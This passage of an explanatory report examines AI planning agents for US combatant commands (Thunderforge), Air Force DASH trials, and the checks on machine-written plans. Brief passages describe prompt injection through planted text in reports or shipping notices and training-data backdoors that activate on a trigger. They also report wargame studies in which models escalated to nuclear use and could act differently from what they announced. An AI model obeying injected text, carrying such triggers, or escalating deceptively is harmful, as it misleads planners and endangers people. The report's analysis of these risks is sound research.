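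DIU's phrase for Thunderforge, "interactive agent-based wargaming", could describe either of two AI wargames, GenWar and SAGE. GenWar uses physics to determine events such as whether a ship runs out of fuel, while SAGE may use a language model to decide who won. How far a staff could rely on the results therefore depends a good deal on which kind of simulation Thunderforge uses.

### SAFE-SiM, Lattice and Microsoft's models

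Scale names the Secure Advanced Framework for Simulation and Modeling (SAFE-SiM) as the simulation for Thunderforge. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, started SAFE-SiM in 2020. Defense News (2020) reported first contracts of $10.1 million for Radiance Technologies and $9.1 million for Cole Engineering Services. DARPA wanted the government to own and control SAFE-SiM, which would keep a command from depending on one company's simulation.

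SAFE-SiM is supposed to simulate operations across a whole theater, from the seafloor to space, including cyber and electronic warfare. Older military simulations usually handle one kind of mission and model interactions poorly, such as those between a satellite, a submarine and a cyberattack. SAFE-SiM is also supposed to take in data at several levels of secrecy, up to the most restricted programs, and tailor the results to different users. A theater plan needs this because the officer arranging the tankers may not be cleared to know everything about the weapons the tankers support.

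The program was still in development when Thunderforge began. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Radiance Technologies to refine faster-than-real-time simulation and modeling for evolving military CONOPS* (2024), DARPA gave Radiance $49.3 million in late November 2024 for a fourth phase, which the company was to finish by November 2026. Scale's team was therefore planning to connect a prototype to a system that was not due to be finished until 20 months into Thunderforge.

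SAFE-SiM runs faster than real time. At a hypothetical 100 times real speed, it would simulate a ten-day campaign in 2.4 hours.

A simulation can also correct the simple arithmetic in the ship example, which treats the destroyer's range as fixed. A ship burns more fuel per mile as it speeds up, very roughly in proportion to the square of its speed. If the commander cuts the deadline from six days to four, the ship must average 26 knots, which reduces its range from 4,000 miles to about 2,360. Without the outbound refueling, it would run out of fuel some 140 miles short of the launch position, so the shorter deadline makes the whole mission depend on one tanker.

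The role of Anduril's Lattice is less clear. In its 2025 announcement, Scale AI presented Lattice as simulation infrastructure but did not explain what it would simulate. Anduril advertised for an engineer to build systems in which people and AI agents write scenarios, give orders to simulated units, inspect the state of the simulation and evaluate courses of action in near real time. The stated goal was to cut planning cycles from days to minutes. The advertisement does not mention Thunderforge and is evidence only of what Anduril hoped to build.

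Lattice and SAFE-SiM therefore appear to overlap. Planners may set up and watch a scenario in Lattice while SAFE-SiM serves as one of the engines that compute it, but neither company has confirmed this division of work.

Scale said that Microsoft's language models would make the system multimodal, meaning it could handle material such as images as well as text. This could be convenient for planners who work with maps and satellite photographs.

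### The "Agentic Planning" case study

Scale's January 2026 paper puts these parts together. It names Thunderforge when describing the contract, the project's aims, the testing at the two commands and the link to SAFE-SiM, but most of the rest is about "Agentic Planning" systems in general, and some of it is about the future. Scale also uses the paper to urge the Pentagon and Congress to give such prototypes permanent funding, which would benefit the company.

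The problem it describes is believable. The military has hundreds of specialized simulation models and relies on a small group of experts, called operations research and systems analysts, to run them. A model can take days to run and produce output that is hard to interpret. According to Scale AI, rigorous modeling is often the first part of planning that a staff abandons in a crisis. If so, commanders lose simulation when the stakes are highest, and even a tool that only made simulations quicker to start would be worth having.

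Scale's design has three layers. In the top layer, planners type questions and requests in plain language. Agents in the middle layer call the simulations and combine their outputs. The bottom layer holds the simulation models, which experts have already validated. A planner could start a run and get an explanation of the results without waiting for an analyst. Scale compares this to the arrival of windows and icons on personal computers, which let ordinary users work without typing commands.

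Software may well load data and extract results faster than analysts do, but the comparison leaves out their judgment about whether a model suits the question. Scale expects analysts to spend the time they save on harder problems. That would work if planners still consulted them before trusting an unfamiliar result, but a planner in a hurry might not.

The agents can also work in a loop. Some retrieve simulation results and write a report that planners can question, while others change the variables and start another run. In the ship example, a first run might show the tanker arriving late. The agents could then test a different meeting point, an earlier departure and a second tanker, and compare the three options for the staff. The planner would see several tested options instead of a single draft, and would be closer to supervising the work than to approving each step.

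Scale calls the full collection of runs a "planning multiverse". It mentions thousands or even hundreds of thousands of permutations in the case study, but promises millions of simulations in the paper's opening letter. None of these figures is a measurement from Thunderforge. At the invented speed used above, 1,000 runs of a ten-day campaign would take 200 machines half a day, and 100,000 runs would take them 50 days. A staff in a crisis would therefore need far more computers, a much simpler simulation or fewer questions.

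Scale also wrote that simulation could validate courses of action in hours or days instead of weeks or months, again without a trial to support the figure. In the case study, Scale called agentic planning a "nascent capability", but in the recommendations it described agentic systems as mature and ready for immediate use. The first description fits a prototype that two commands were still testing.

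### What existed by January 2026

The multi-agent critique seems to have been the most advanced part. beSpacific reports that Indo-Pacific Command tried some of Thunderforge's AI capabilities in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage. According to the same account, the system would "ultimately" query internal databases, run military-grade simulations and connect to SAFE-SiM. The full path in the ship example, from the officer's request to a comparison of simulated options, was therefore still a design in mid-2025.

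Six months later, Scale AI wrote that testing was under way at both commands but did not say which functions the staffs were testing. It described SAFE-SiM as "among the first" simulations to be integrated into Thunderforge, which could mean that the connection already worked or that it would be built next. It said access to all the department's other models would come "eventually".

Scale was clearer about live data. It imagines plans that update themselves as satellite images, intercepted signals and reports from friendly units arrive, but calls this "not yet a capability". So the system would not detect by itself that the tanker had broken down that morning. Someone would have to enter the news or update the database, then run the plan again.

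## Trials in 2025: how fast and how sound the plans were

### Pacific Sentry

Thunderforge's first known use was in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which Indo-Pacific Command's headquarters and its subordinate commands fight a simulated enemy. The 2025 exercise had two parts. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, described both to a reporter at a Scale AI conference in Washington a few days before the second part began. According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, the first part took place in early April and used AI tools already on the market. Stephenson called them "reasoning models" (language models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering) but did not name the products. For the second part, the command planned to combine these models with Thunderforge's agents and with simulation to assess courses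 of action. IEEE Spectrum mentions a tabletop test in June, which fits that plan.

Stephenson called the language model "just a stepping stone to agentic warfare". He wanted it to eventually help the staff understand a battle in progress and judge how their own side was doing, which is harder than assessing options before the battle starts. He also expected AI to speed up the command's simulations.

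These were aims, and neither the command, DIU nor Scale has published performance measurements from either part of the exercise, such as planning times, error counts or a comparison with officers who worked without the agents.

Thunderforge's effect on planning would have been hard to isolate. Pacific Sentry helps the subordinate commands earn their certification as ready for combat, so the organizers had little reason to make half the staff work without help for comparison. Other AI tools were probably present too. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's AI office planned to run its own experiment during the same exercise. In the previous experiment in that series, in April, the office had connected several companies' generative AI tools to work on intelligence, logistics and other functions, and a defense official did not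 answer questions about who made them. If a planning team finished ahead of schedule in June, it would be difficult to tell which product was responsible.

The command kept trying other companies' software. In November 2025 it ran a week-long digital wargame with allies, which Lockheed Martin hosted. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Warfighter Experiment 2025* (2025) credits Lockheed's AI tools with producing courses of action faster, but again gives no figures.

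### Europe, and Scale's account in December

No public record shows European Command using Thunderforge in an exercise in 2025. In the spring, Defense One described the command's use of it as still to come. Scale's January 2026 paper mentions testing at both commands but names no event. A later advertisement, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises "real-world results" from both commands but does not name a European exercise either.

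The nearest trial in Europe used Maven, a Pentagon AI project that began in 2017, rather than Thunderforge. In September 2025 the Army's Southern European Task Force, Africa, used Maven to help test its crisis plans in a wargame at Vicenza, Italy. One of its planners said the AI helped staff search data, answer questions about doctrine and build prototype simulations. Military Times (2025) reported that the Army gave no details of the game. The headquarters also plans mainly for Africa, so the trial is of little use for judging what Thunderforge might do in Stuttgart.

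In December 2025 Dan Tadross and Jared Yonker, a senior director at Scale, discussed Thunderforge's progress in a video for The Washington Times. The newspaper's summary gives no results and describes the program as still "trying to develop" AI for planning and operations.

For numbers, then, one has to look at other software on smaller problems.

### Ten options in eight seconds

The Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, several companies and a team of military programmers had two weeks to build and test software for one narrow part of directing an air battle. The users were battle managers, who watch the battle on screens and tell aircraft and other forces what to do. The Air Force has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of Thunderforge's builders took part.

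The first experiment, in April, brought together four companies, the military programmers, and American and Canadian battle managers, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force said that AI had made the work seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In July the task was "match effectors", the Air Force's term for choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. It is one of 52 decisions into which the service divides the process of command. Six companies and one military team competed. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the event, and the resulting article, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), describes a fairly generic scenario in which friendly aircraft enter enemy territory,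 bomb targets or shoot down aircraft, and leave. The developers tried their code in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers using it. When a new task appeared, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking.

The choice is difficult because a single strike may need one weapon on one aircraft, another on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link, according to Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers. The simulation also included Army missile defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, which several airmen found challenging to use. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger said he would automatically think of a reconnaissance plane to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Software that lists every service's equipment can help here even if it is no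 faster than a person.

The software was much faster than people, though accounts differ on how much faster. The most widely repeated figures came from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that leads DASH. (He has no connection with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as Breaking Defense's *Artificial intelligence is everywhere* (2025) also pointed out.) He told reporters in September that the software had generated ten options in roughly eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported a 400-fold difference, which is correct for the time per option (0.8 seconds against 320). Measured by how long the commander waits for an answer, the difference is 120-fold.

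Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the speedup at only sixteen-fold but did not explain the calculation. He may have averaged across all the tools, or included the time people needed to use the output, whereas the general described a single fast run. One of the airmen recalled that the task took about ten minutes by hand. By all these accounts, the software saved minutes per decision, but the multiples are too imprecise to rely on.

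Ohlund said that two companies' tools had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. That is about 300 per problem, which a battle manager would need 50 minutes to read at ten seconds each. In practice people would look at the top of the list, so how well the software ranks solutions matters far more than how many it produces. The Air Force has not published how often the top-ranked solution was sound.

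Officials seemed to disagree about the quality of the plans. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Gen. Claude said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and gave the example of using a heat-seeking weapon on a cloudy day. A few days earlier, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) had reported accuracy on par with human performance. These accounts can both be true, because people under pressure also propose plans that would fail.

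Even if the software and people make errors at the same rate, the software leaves the staff with more errors to find because it produces more options. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. Ohlund said that a single correction to the code would have raised this above 90 percent, but this is an estimate, since he did not report a second run. At 70 percent, ten options contain three bad ones on average, while three options from equally fallible people contain about one. Of 6,000 options, 1,800 would be bad at 70 percent and 600 at 90 percent.

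### Ninety-seven percent against 48

The third experiment took place in September 2025, with six companies, the military programmers, and battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, place it at Nellis Air Force Base. According to Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the host squadron belongs to Nellis but held the experiment in its unclassified offices in downtown Las Vegas. Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, wrote the official account of the results.

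This time the software had to write a complete course of action for an air battle, a sequence of moves that carries out the commander's intent. A bomber might approach a target from several directions, and each route would need a different mix of refueling, intelligence, cyber support and attacks on air defenses. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) lists two standard Air Force tasks, planning an airstrike and finding new bases for aircraft whose home field was damaged, and two less common ones, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift.

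The software produced courses of action in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, timing, force mix and route. The Air Force rated 97 percent of the best tool's options as viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard.

This is the most impressive published result for machine-written military plans in 2025, but it is incompletely reported. Henley does not say who rated the plans, whether the raters knew which ones came from software, or how many they rated. If people wrote only 25 options, the 48 percent could easily be off by 20 points in either direction, though the gap would still be large. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general, without giving the other tools' scores. When several products compete in a short test, the winner usually benefits from some luck. The reported speeds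 also differ slightly. Ohlund said the machines were "up to 90%" faster, but going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95 percent.

Ohlund acknowledged the limits in an interview with Breaking Defense. The organizers had chosen problems outside the battle managers' normal training, gave them an hour, and deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, which ran from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of it during the game, whereas Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

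The 48 percent figure comes from people working partly on unusual problems, with data that was new to them. They presumably did better on the ordinary airstrike than on the drifting ship, but nobody has published separate scores. Real crises also bring unusual problems and leave little time to read, so the test put people at roughly the same disadvantage as a war would.

The winning software had a different kind of help from its developers. Before the test, Ohlund said, they had put all the data into one consistent form, reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for the software. For example, they would have had to convert the units if one table gave ranges in nautical miles and another in kilometers. The published time of under a minute does not include this work.

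How much the preparation matters depends on how often someone has to repeat it. Suppose, as an invented example, that it took two people one working day each, or 960 minutes in total. If the software then saves one person 18 minutes per problem, it has to solve 54 problems to save more time than the preparation took. A command that reuses the same weapons tables for months would pass that point quickly, but a staff whose tables arrive in a new format each week might never reach it.

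Weather had caused trouble in July, and the 97 percent is weak evidence that developers had fixed the fault that Gen. Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Working around an announced closure is a different problem from noticing, unprompted, that cloud will blind a particular sensor.

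The Air Force also reported that its team saw no hallucinations, which is believable given the small, clean, human-checked set of facts available. But First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began as a skeptic, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

### Why the two results differ

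The 70 percent figure from July came from a tool that Ohlund had picked out as an example of an easily corrected fault, and the 97 percent figure from September came from the best tool on a different task. The difference between them therefore doesn't show how much the tools improved between the two experiments. Some improvement may well be real, since many of the July companies came back and had already learned what battle managers needed.

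The data also changed. In July, Mohan said that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force should organize its data better. One company complained that it had to merge sources itself and asked the government to release the data earlier. In September, at least one company merged the sources thoroughly, and it won. This suggests that much of the gain came from people cleaning the data, though no one tested the same software on both cleaned and uncleaned data.

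Part of the machines' lead in the September experiment came from people performing worse than they had in July. In July the software made about as many errors as people did. In September people failed more than half the time, in a scenario that the organizers had deliberately made unfamiliar.

### From an air battle to a theater

Two of these benefits should carry over fairly well to Indo-Pacific Command. The first is the ability to search through many combinations of ships, aircraft and support without missing any, which would help most with allocating scarce resources. The second is the help for officers who know only their own service's equipment.

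The soundness figures apply much less well to theater planning. A rater can check an air plan against fuel, range and timing in a few minutes, but a theater plan rests on assumptions about allies and the enemy that a rater can't settle with a spreadsheet in a briefing package. Its data comes from many systems and changes daily, so no one can clean all of it up in advance. A theater plan with its annexes is also far longer than the DASH briefing, which ran to about 20 pages.

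Speed at one step also matters less in a longer process. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If all 13 took equal time, which they surely don't, a tool that did this step instantly would shorten planning by less than 8 percent.

The Air Force has since begun to link the steps. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes a two-week experiment in Las Vegas, called MASH, in which several AI tools worked together. This is closer to Thunderforge's design, because errors can pass from one tool to the next. Another DASH, in 2026, put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that researchers collected data on the crew's workload, and that the research team's leader saw the same need in both services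 for software that frees people's attention.

### A NATO wargame with and without people

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which trains the alliance's headquarters, tested language models in wargaming on November 28, 2025. The experiment was called Frontlines of Rasputitsa, after the season when mud makes roads in Russia and Ukraine nearly impassable. The staff wanted to know whether a language model could judge moves under the rules, help players, run one side by itself and write scenarios. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases.

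In the first, AI played a complete wargame with no people involved. The story it produced was coherent, but the game had "critical procedural failures", meaning serious breaches of its rules. This combination is awkward for a planning staff because a coherent account of a battle is easy to believe, and a reader would have to check the moves against the rules to find out that it could not have happened.

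People joined in for the second phase. The model explained the rules to them well but was poor at applying the rules accurately. For the third phase, the organizers rewrote the rules in a structured format, with fixed fields instead of prose, and ran the cooperative game again. Compliance with the rules and the clarity of the model's rulings both improved significantly.

The centre published no scores and did not name the language model, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The people in the third phase had also played before, which may have helped. Still, the pattern resembles the one in Las Vegas, where the best software came from makers who had first reworked the briefing package. It also supports GenWar's choice to leave the rules to a physics simulation. In late 2025, a wargame in which a language model both played and refereed would have been a poor test of a war plan.

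### Staff officers with Scale's earlier assistant

The trial with the setting most like Thunderforge's took place at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025. Officers on a course for the staffs of theater armies, the headquarters that run the Army's part of a regional command, played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of what they had seen in earlier games, the organizers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start of the game, but the officers asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

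*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in Military Strategy Magazine, reports that Donovan's plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. The team built on the plan, and about thirty minutes into play the officers realized they lacked the resources it assumed. Even then, one officer defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call the effect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and recommend that planners think a problem through before consulting the software.

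Their second case comes from July 1, when Army strategists on an introductory course had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students settled on a far less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended, so they did not just follow its advice. But they never considered Taiwan. Donovan's output did not mention it, and neither had the scenario or the students' papers.

Wilcox and Metcalf draw the broad conclusion from this that generative AI can only extend patterns from its training data. They argue that it cannot do what philosophers call abductive reasoning, which is coming up with an explanation or a possibility that nobody has given it, and that better prompting will not overcome this.

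The Taiwan case is weak evidence for such a general claim. A language model's training data includes a lot about Taiwan and China, so the model failed to use relevant information rather than lacking it, and a question such as "what else in the region could this affect?" might well have fixed that. The students missed the same point, though they can presumably reason abductively. GPT-4o was also more than a year old by then, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal and experiential.

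They also cite an earlier game with staff from US Army North, in which language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering long exchanges. They conclude that agents built on such models do not yet justify reorganizing staffs. Scale's design addresses part of this objection by using simulations and databases for calculation and movement, but an agent still has to decide when to call them and with what inputs.

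The July 18 game is more persuasive because it shows a sequence of events that could happen with any model. The plan arrived early, looked finished and contained an error that trained officers took half an hour to notice. But this was a single game with one team. Officers working without Donovan might have made a different mistake, and Wilcox and Metcalf give no score for such a group. The team also used Donovan as a chat assistant, whereas Thunderforge's agents, as Scale described them in 2025, would examine a plan from several angles. A logistics agent might have caught this error, or it might have made the flawed plan seem more credible.

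A more favorable report came from an AI-supported wargame that the Army's Command and General Staff College held in November 2025. According to an analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026), AI helped novice planners complete more work and apply doctrine more deeply. The same article credits the DASH experiments with cutting the time for adjudicating wargames from hours to minutes. The Air Force's published figures are for writing options, which went from minutes to seconds, so the result may have been distorted as articles repeated it.

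### Staffs with and without agents

In its 2026 policy paper *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI itself says that AI wargaming produces promising pilots but "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchases. The company asks the deputy secretary of defense to require every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with agents to staffs without them. It argues that without such trials, senior leaders will lack credible proof of which tools improve planning speed, the quality of courses of action, the identification of risks and staff performance under pressure.

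This is a good proposal, although the company making it also wants the military to adopt agents widely and, in the same paper, calls them mature enough for that. A comparison could repeat the weaknesses of DASH if it started timing after the data was clean, used problems that only one side could handle, or let raters know which plans came from a machine. The total time should also include the time officers spend finding and correcting errors.

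Scale cites early experiments at the Army War College and the Air Force's LeMay Center as evidence of the tools' capabilities and risks. It does not mention Thunderforge, the only program in which it had already introduced agents to a combatant command's planners.

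## Errors in machine-written plans and the checks on them

Bryce Goodman, who led Thunderforge for DIU, gives the example of a language model writing a convincing plan that, on closer reading, sends a warship through Australia. In the passage that beSpacific reproduces, he says such output seems thoughtful until someone questions the reasoning and finds no real logic in it. Anyone with a map would catch that error, but most of the errors that could get past a planning staff look far more ordinary.

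The simplest error in a machine-written plan is a false fact. An agent looking for somewhere to unload tanks might report that the water beside a pier is 12 meters deep when the surveyed depth is 9. A ship that needs more than 9 meters would have to anchor offshore, and unloading could take days longer.

Goodman's warship example involves an impossible movement. A more likely error of this kind involves timing. For example, a plan might have a transport aircraft finish unloading in Guam and start loading in Hawaii two hours later, and each entry would look fine on its own page even though the flight takes about seven hours.

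A plan can also contradict itself even when each fact and movement in it is correct. It might keep a landing force hidden until the last day, yet depend on the enemy shifting its reserves earlier in response to that force. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. League and Dawson took this as a sign that models sometimes recite history instead of reasoning from the situation. A planning agent with the same habit could write a fluent plan that doesn't fit the war being fought.

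Hidden assumptions about the enemy are harder to spot. For example, a timetable that sends unescorted tankers through a strait depends on enemy submarines staying away. Human planners write down their assumptions during mission analysis, but a model's plan may contain an unstated assumption that came from its training text.

Bad data can spoil a plan even if the reasoning is sound. A fuel depot that was full last week may be empty today. An enemy can also plant data, and Scale AI warns of hidden instructions in reports, emails or web pages that an agent reads. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from information, so a sentence in a shipping notice could lead an agent to leave a usable port out of the plan. Some attacks start earlier, in the training data or a software component, and have no effect until a particular trigger appears, so routine tests may miss them.

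A system's behavior can change when its builder replaces the model. Even with the same instructions and data, the simulated enemy may become bolder or more timid. A staff unaware of the replacement might think it had learned something about the real enemy.

### Ten steps at 98 percent

When agents pass work along a chain, they also pass along their mistakes. Suppose a plan takes ten steps, and each has a 98 percent chance of being right, regardless of errors in the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. With 35 steps, the chance of a fully correct plan falls below half. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even at 99 percent per step, it falls below half at 69 steps.

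This is only a rough guide, because some errors do no harm and real errors are rarely independent. In one coding test that the paper cites, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. GPT-4 is an old model, but people also tend to make further mistakes when they build on a bad start. In another study the paper cites, of 2,518 agent runs, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In a third, coding agents' failures tended to begin early and show symptoms late. In the earlier destroyer example, a wrong fuel figure in the second step might go unnoticed until the ninth, when the tanker turns up in an odd place.

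Checking each step before the next one begins can help a great deal. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works through the mathematics. If the checker never makes a mistake and the agent retries until its answer passes, no errors remain. With 98 percent accuracy per step, the ten steps then take 10.2 attempts on average. Real checkers miss some errors. The figures below are for the same ten steps and assume that the checker never rejects a right answer and that each retry is independent of earlier attempts.

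| How the system checks each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| No check | 82% |
| A checker that catches half of the errors | 90% |
| A checker that catches nine errors in ten | 98% |
| A majority vote among three independent attempts | 99% |
| The same vote, if half of the errors come from a record that all three attempts read | 90% |

Voting can work over very long chains of steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a model answered each small step repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes. By the paper's calculation, this could produce a million correct steps in a row even if the model got nearly one step in ten wrong. The attempts have to be independent, and the right answer has to be the most likely one. The method suits questions such as whether the water at a pier is deep enough for a ship, but not predictions of what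 an enemy admiral will do next.

A headquarters is closer to the case in the last row of the table, because its agents read the same databases. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, notes that agents given the same wrong source may all repeat its error, so a large margin in the vote can reflect a single mistake. If a staff sent only close votes to an officer for review, a unanimous mistake would enter the plan unchecked.

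Shared errors don't necessarily make bad plans more common. If a corrupted database spoiled all ten steps of a plan 2 percent of the time, and nothing else went wrong, 98 percent of plans would be correct. But retries and votes that relied on that database would never catch the errors in the other 2 percent.

### What each check can catch

DIU wanted audit trails, and Scale recommends recording where critical inputs came from and who handled them. If a plan says a pier has 12 meters of water and cites a harbor survey, an officer can check the survey in a minute and find that the depth is 9 meters. The citation's date may also show that the survey is old. But if the survey is wrong, or an enemy has altered it, the citation makes the error look more credible. Citations also can't reveal assumptions that the plan never states or show that its conclusions follow from the facts. Checking 400 citations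 at a minute each would take almost seven hours.

Some developers have the model write out its reasoning, but Scale advises against relying on this because a convincing explanation can hide an error or manipulation.

A second agent that criticizes the plan can read every page, which a busy officer can't. It has a good chance of noticing an obvious error, such as an aircraft scheduled to cross the Pacific in two hours. However, *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tested how well language models judge the individual steps in other agents' work, found that the models overlooked factual errors, especially small ones in long texts. They also missed flaws in reasoning, such as an agent repeating a failed action, and marked some correct steps as wrong by applying rules that did not exist.

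False alarms could be a serious nuisance in a large plan. In a hypothetical plan with 200 steps, four of them wrong, a critic that finds three of the errors but also flags 5 percent of the correct steps would give the officer about 13 warnings, ten of them false. A critic that uses a different model should share fewer of the planner's mistakes, though both would still read the same records.

Physics-based simulation is the best check on impossible movements. With an accurate map, it would stop Goodman's warship at the coast, and it would also prevent the aircraft from arriving five hours early. But it will not detect a false fact that is physically possible, such as a fuel depot recorded as full when it is empty.

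A simulation's results for a whole plan can vary widely with the enemy behavior it assumes. Suppose a convoy gets through a strait in 95 percent of simulated runs if enemy submarines stay in port and in 40 percent if they attack. A planner who puts the chance of an attack at one in ten would expect the convoy to get through about 90 percent of the time, while one who puts it at one in two would expect about 68 percent. Another thousand runs would make the 95 and 40 percent figures more precise, but wouldn't show which planner's estimate of the chance of an attack is right.

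An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, also warns against false precision and argues that more exact combat results would not improve most wargames. Andrew Mara of the Johns Hopkins laboratory behind GenWar told Breaking Defense that the goal of AI wargaming "isn't to find 'the answer'". He wants it to produce odd outcomes and recurring patterns for people to think about. That use is sensible and more modest than Scale's promise of "validated" courses of action.

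Tests with operators can uncover problems that none of these checks would. A planner at European Command may know that an ally's parliament has to approve the use of an airfield, even if no database records it. Watching officers work also shows whether they notice errors in time, as the Army War College game did. However, officers can overlook the same things a model omits, as the students did with Taiwan, and an exercise covers only a few situations. Its results may not hold after the builder replaces the model.

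### When models play the enemy

If Thunderforge's agents play wargames, a language model may decide how the enemy behaves. Researchers have been testing models in such roles for several years, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two experiments from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a US-China crisis. The models in both studies are now far out of date.

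Payne, a professor at King's College London, had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 percent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports tactical use in 95 percent of games. These figures are compatible if the paper counts every game in which either player used the weapons. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately,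 once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. In one game, Claude held a large territorial lead on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. A human planner could easily make the same mistake, but would probably have to defend that judgment to colleagues.

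League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result from Payne's. In their game, models playing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute found ways to avoid war, even after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts gave that state the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu as Payne's did, so they can't say which difference mattered.

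If their explanation is right, it is a problem for military planning, because the conditions under which League and Dawson saw escalation are normal in a planning wargame. A diplomat may enter a crisis without a fixed goal, but a campaign plan starts from a mission statement, and the staff would normally give the simulated enemy an objective too.

Panda and Reddie blame the training text more. Famous works on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Private doubts seldom reach the internet. Panda and Reddie conclude that games played only by models reveal little about how people would fight, though they do reveal something about the models. They would still use models to write scenarios, suggest enemy responses to human players and analyze notes afterward. By their argument,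 an agent could usefully propose enemy moves for a J2 officer to consider, but a thousand games between agents would be weak evidence about a real enemy.

### Two benchmarks from Scale and CSIS

Scale has also worked with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, to study models' strategic tendencies. Scale builds Thunderforge and sells AI testing, so it has an interest in what such studies find and in persuading the government to pay for more of them. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, lead author on both papers, also co-wrote the case for smaller, AI-equipped staffs with Scale's Strohmeyer.

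The first benchmark, or standard set of test questions, came out in March 2025. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Varying the countries in the scenarios produced 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the only choice was whether to use force, Qwen, Gemini and Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia.

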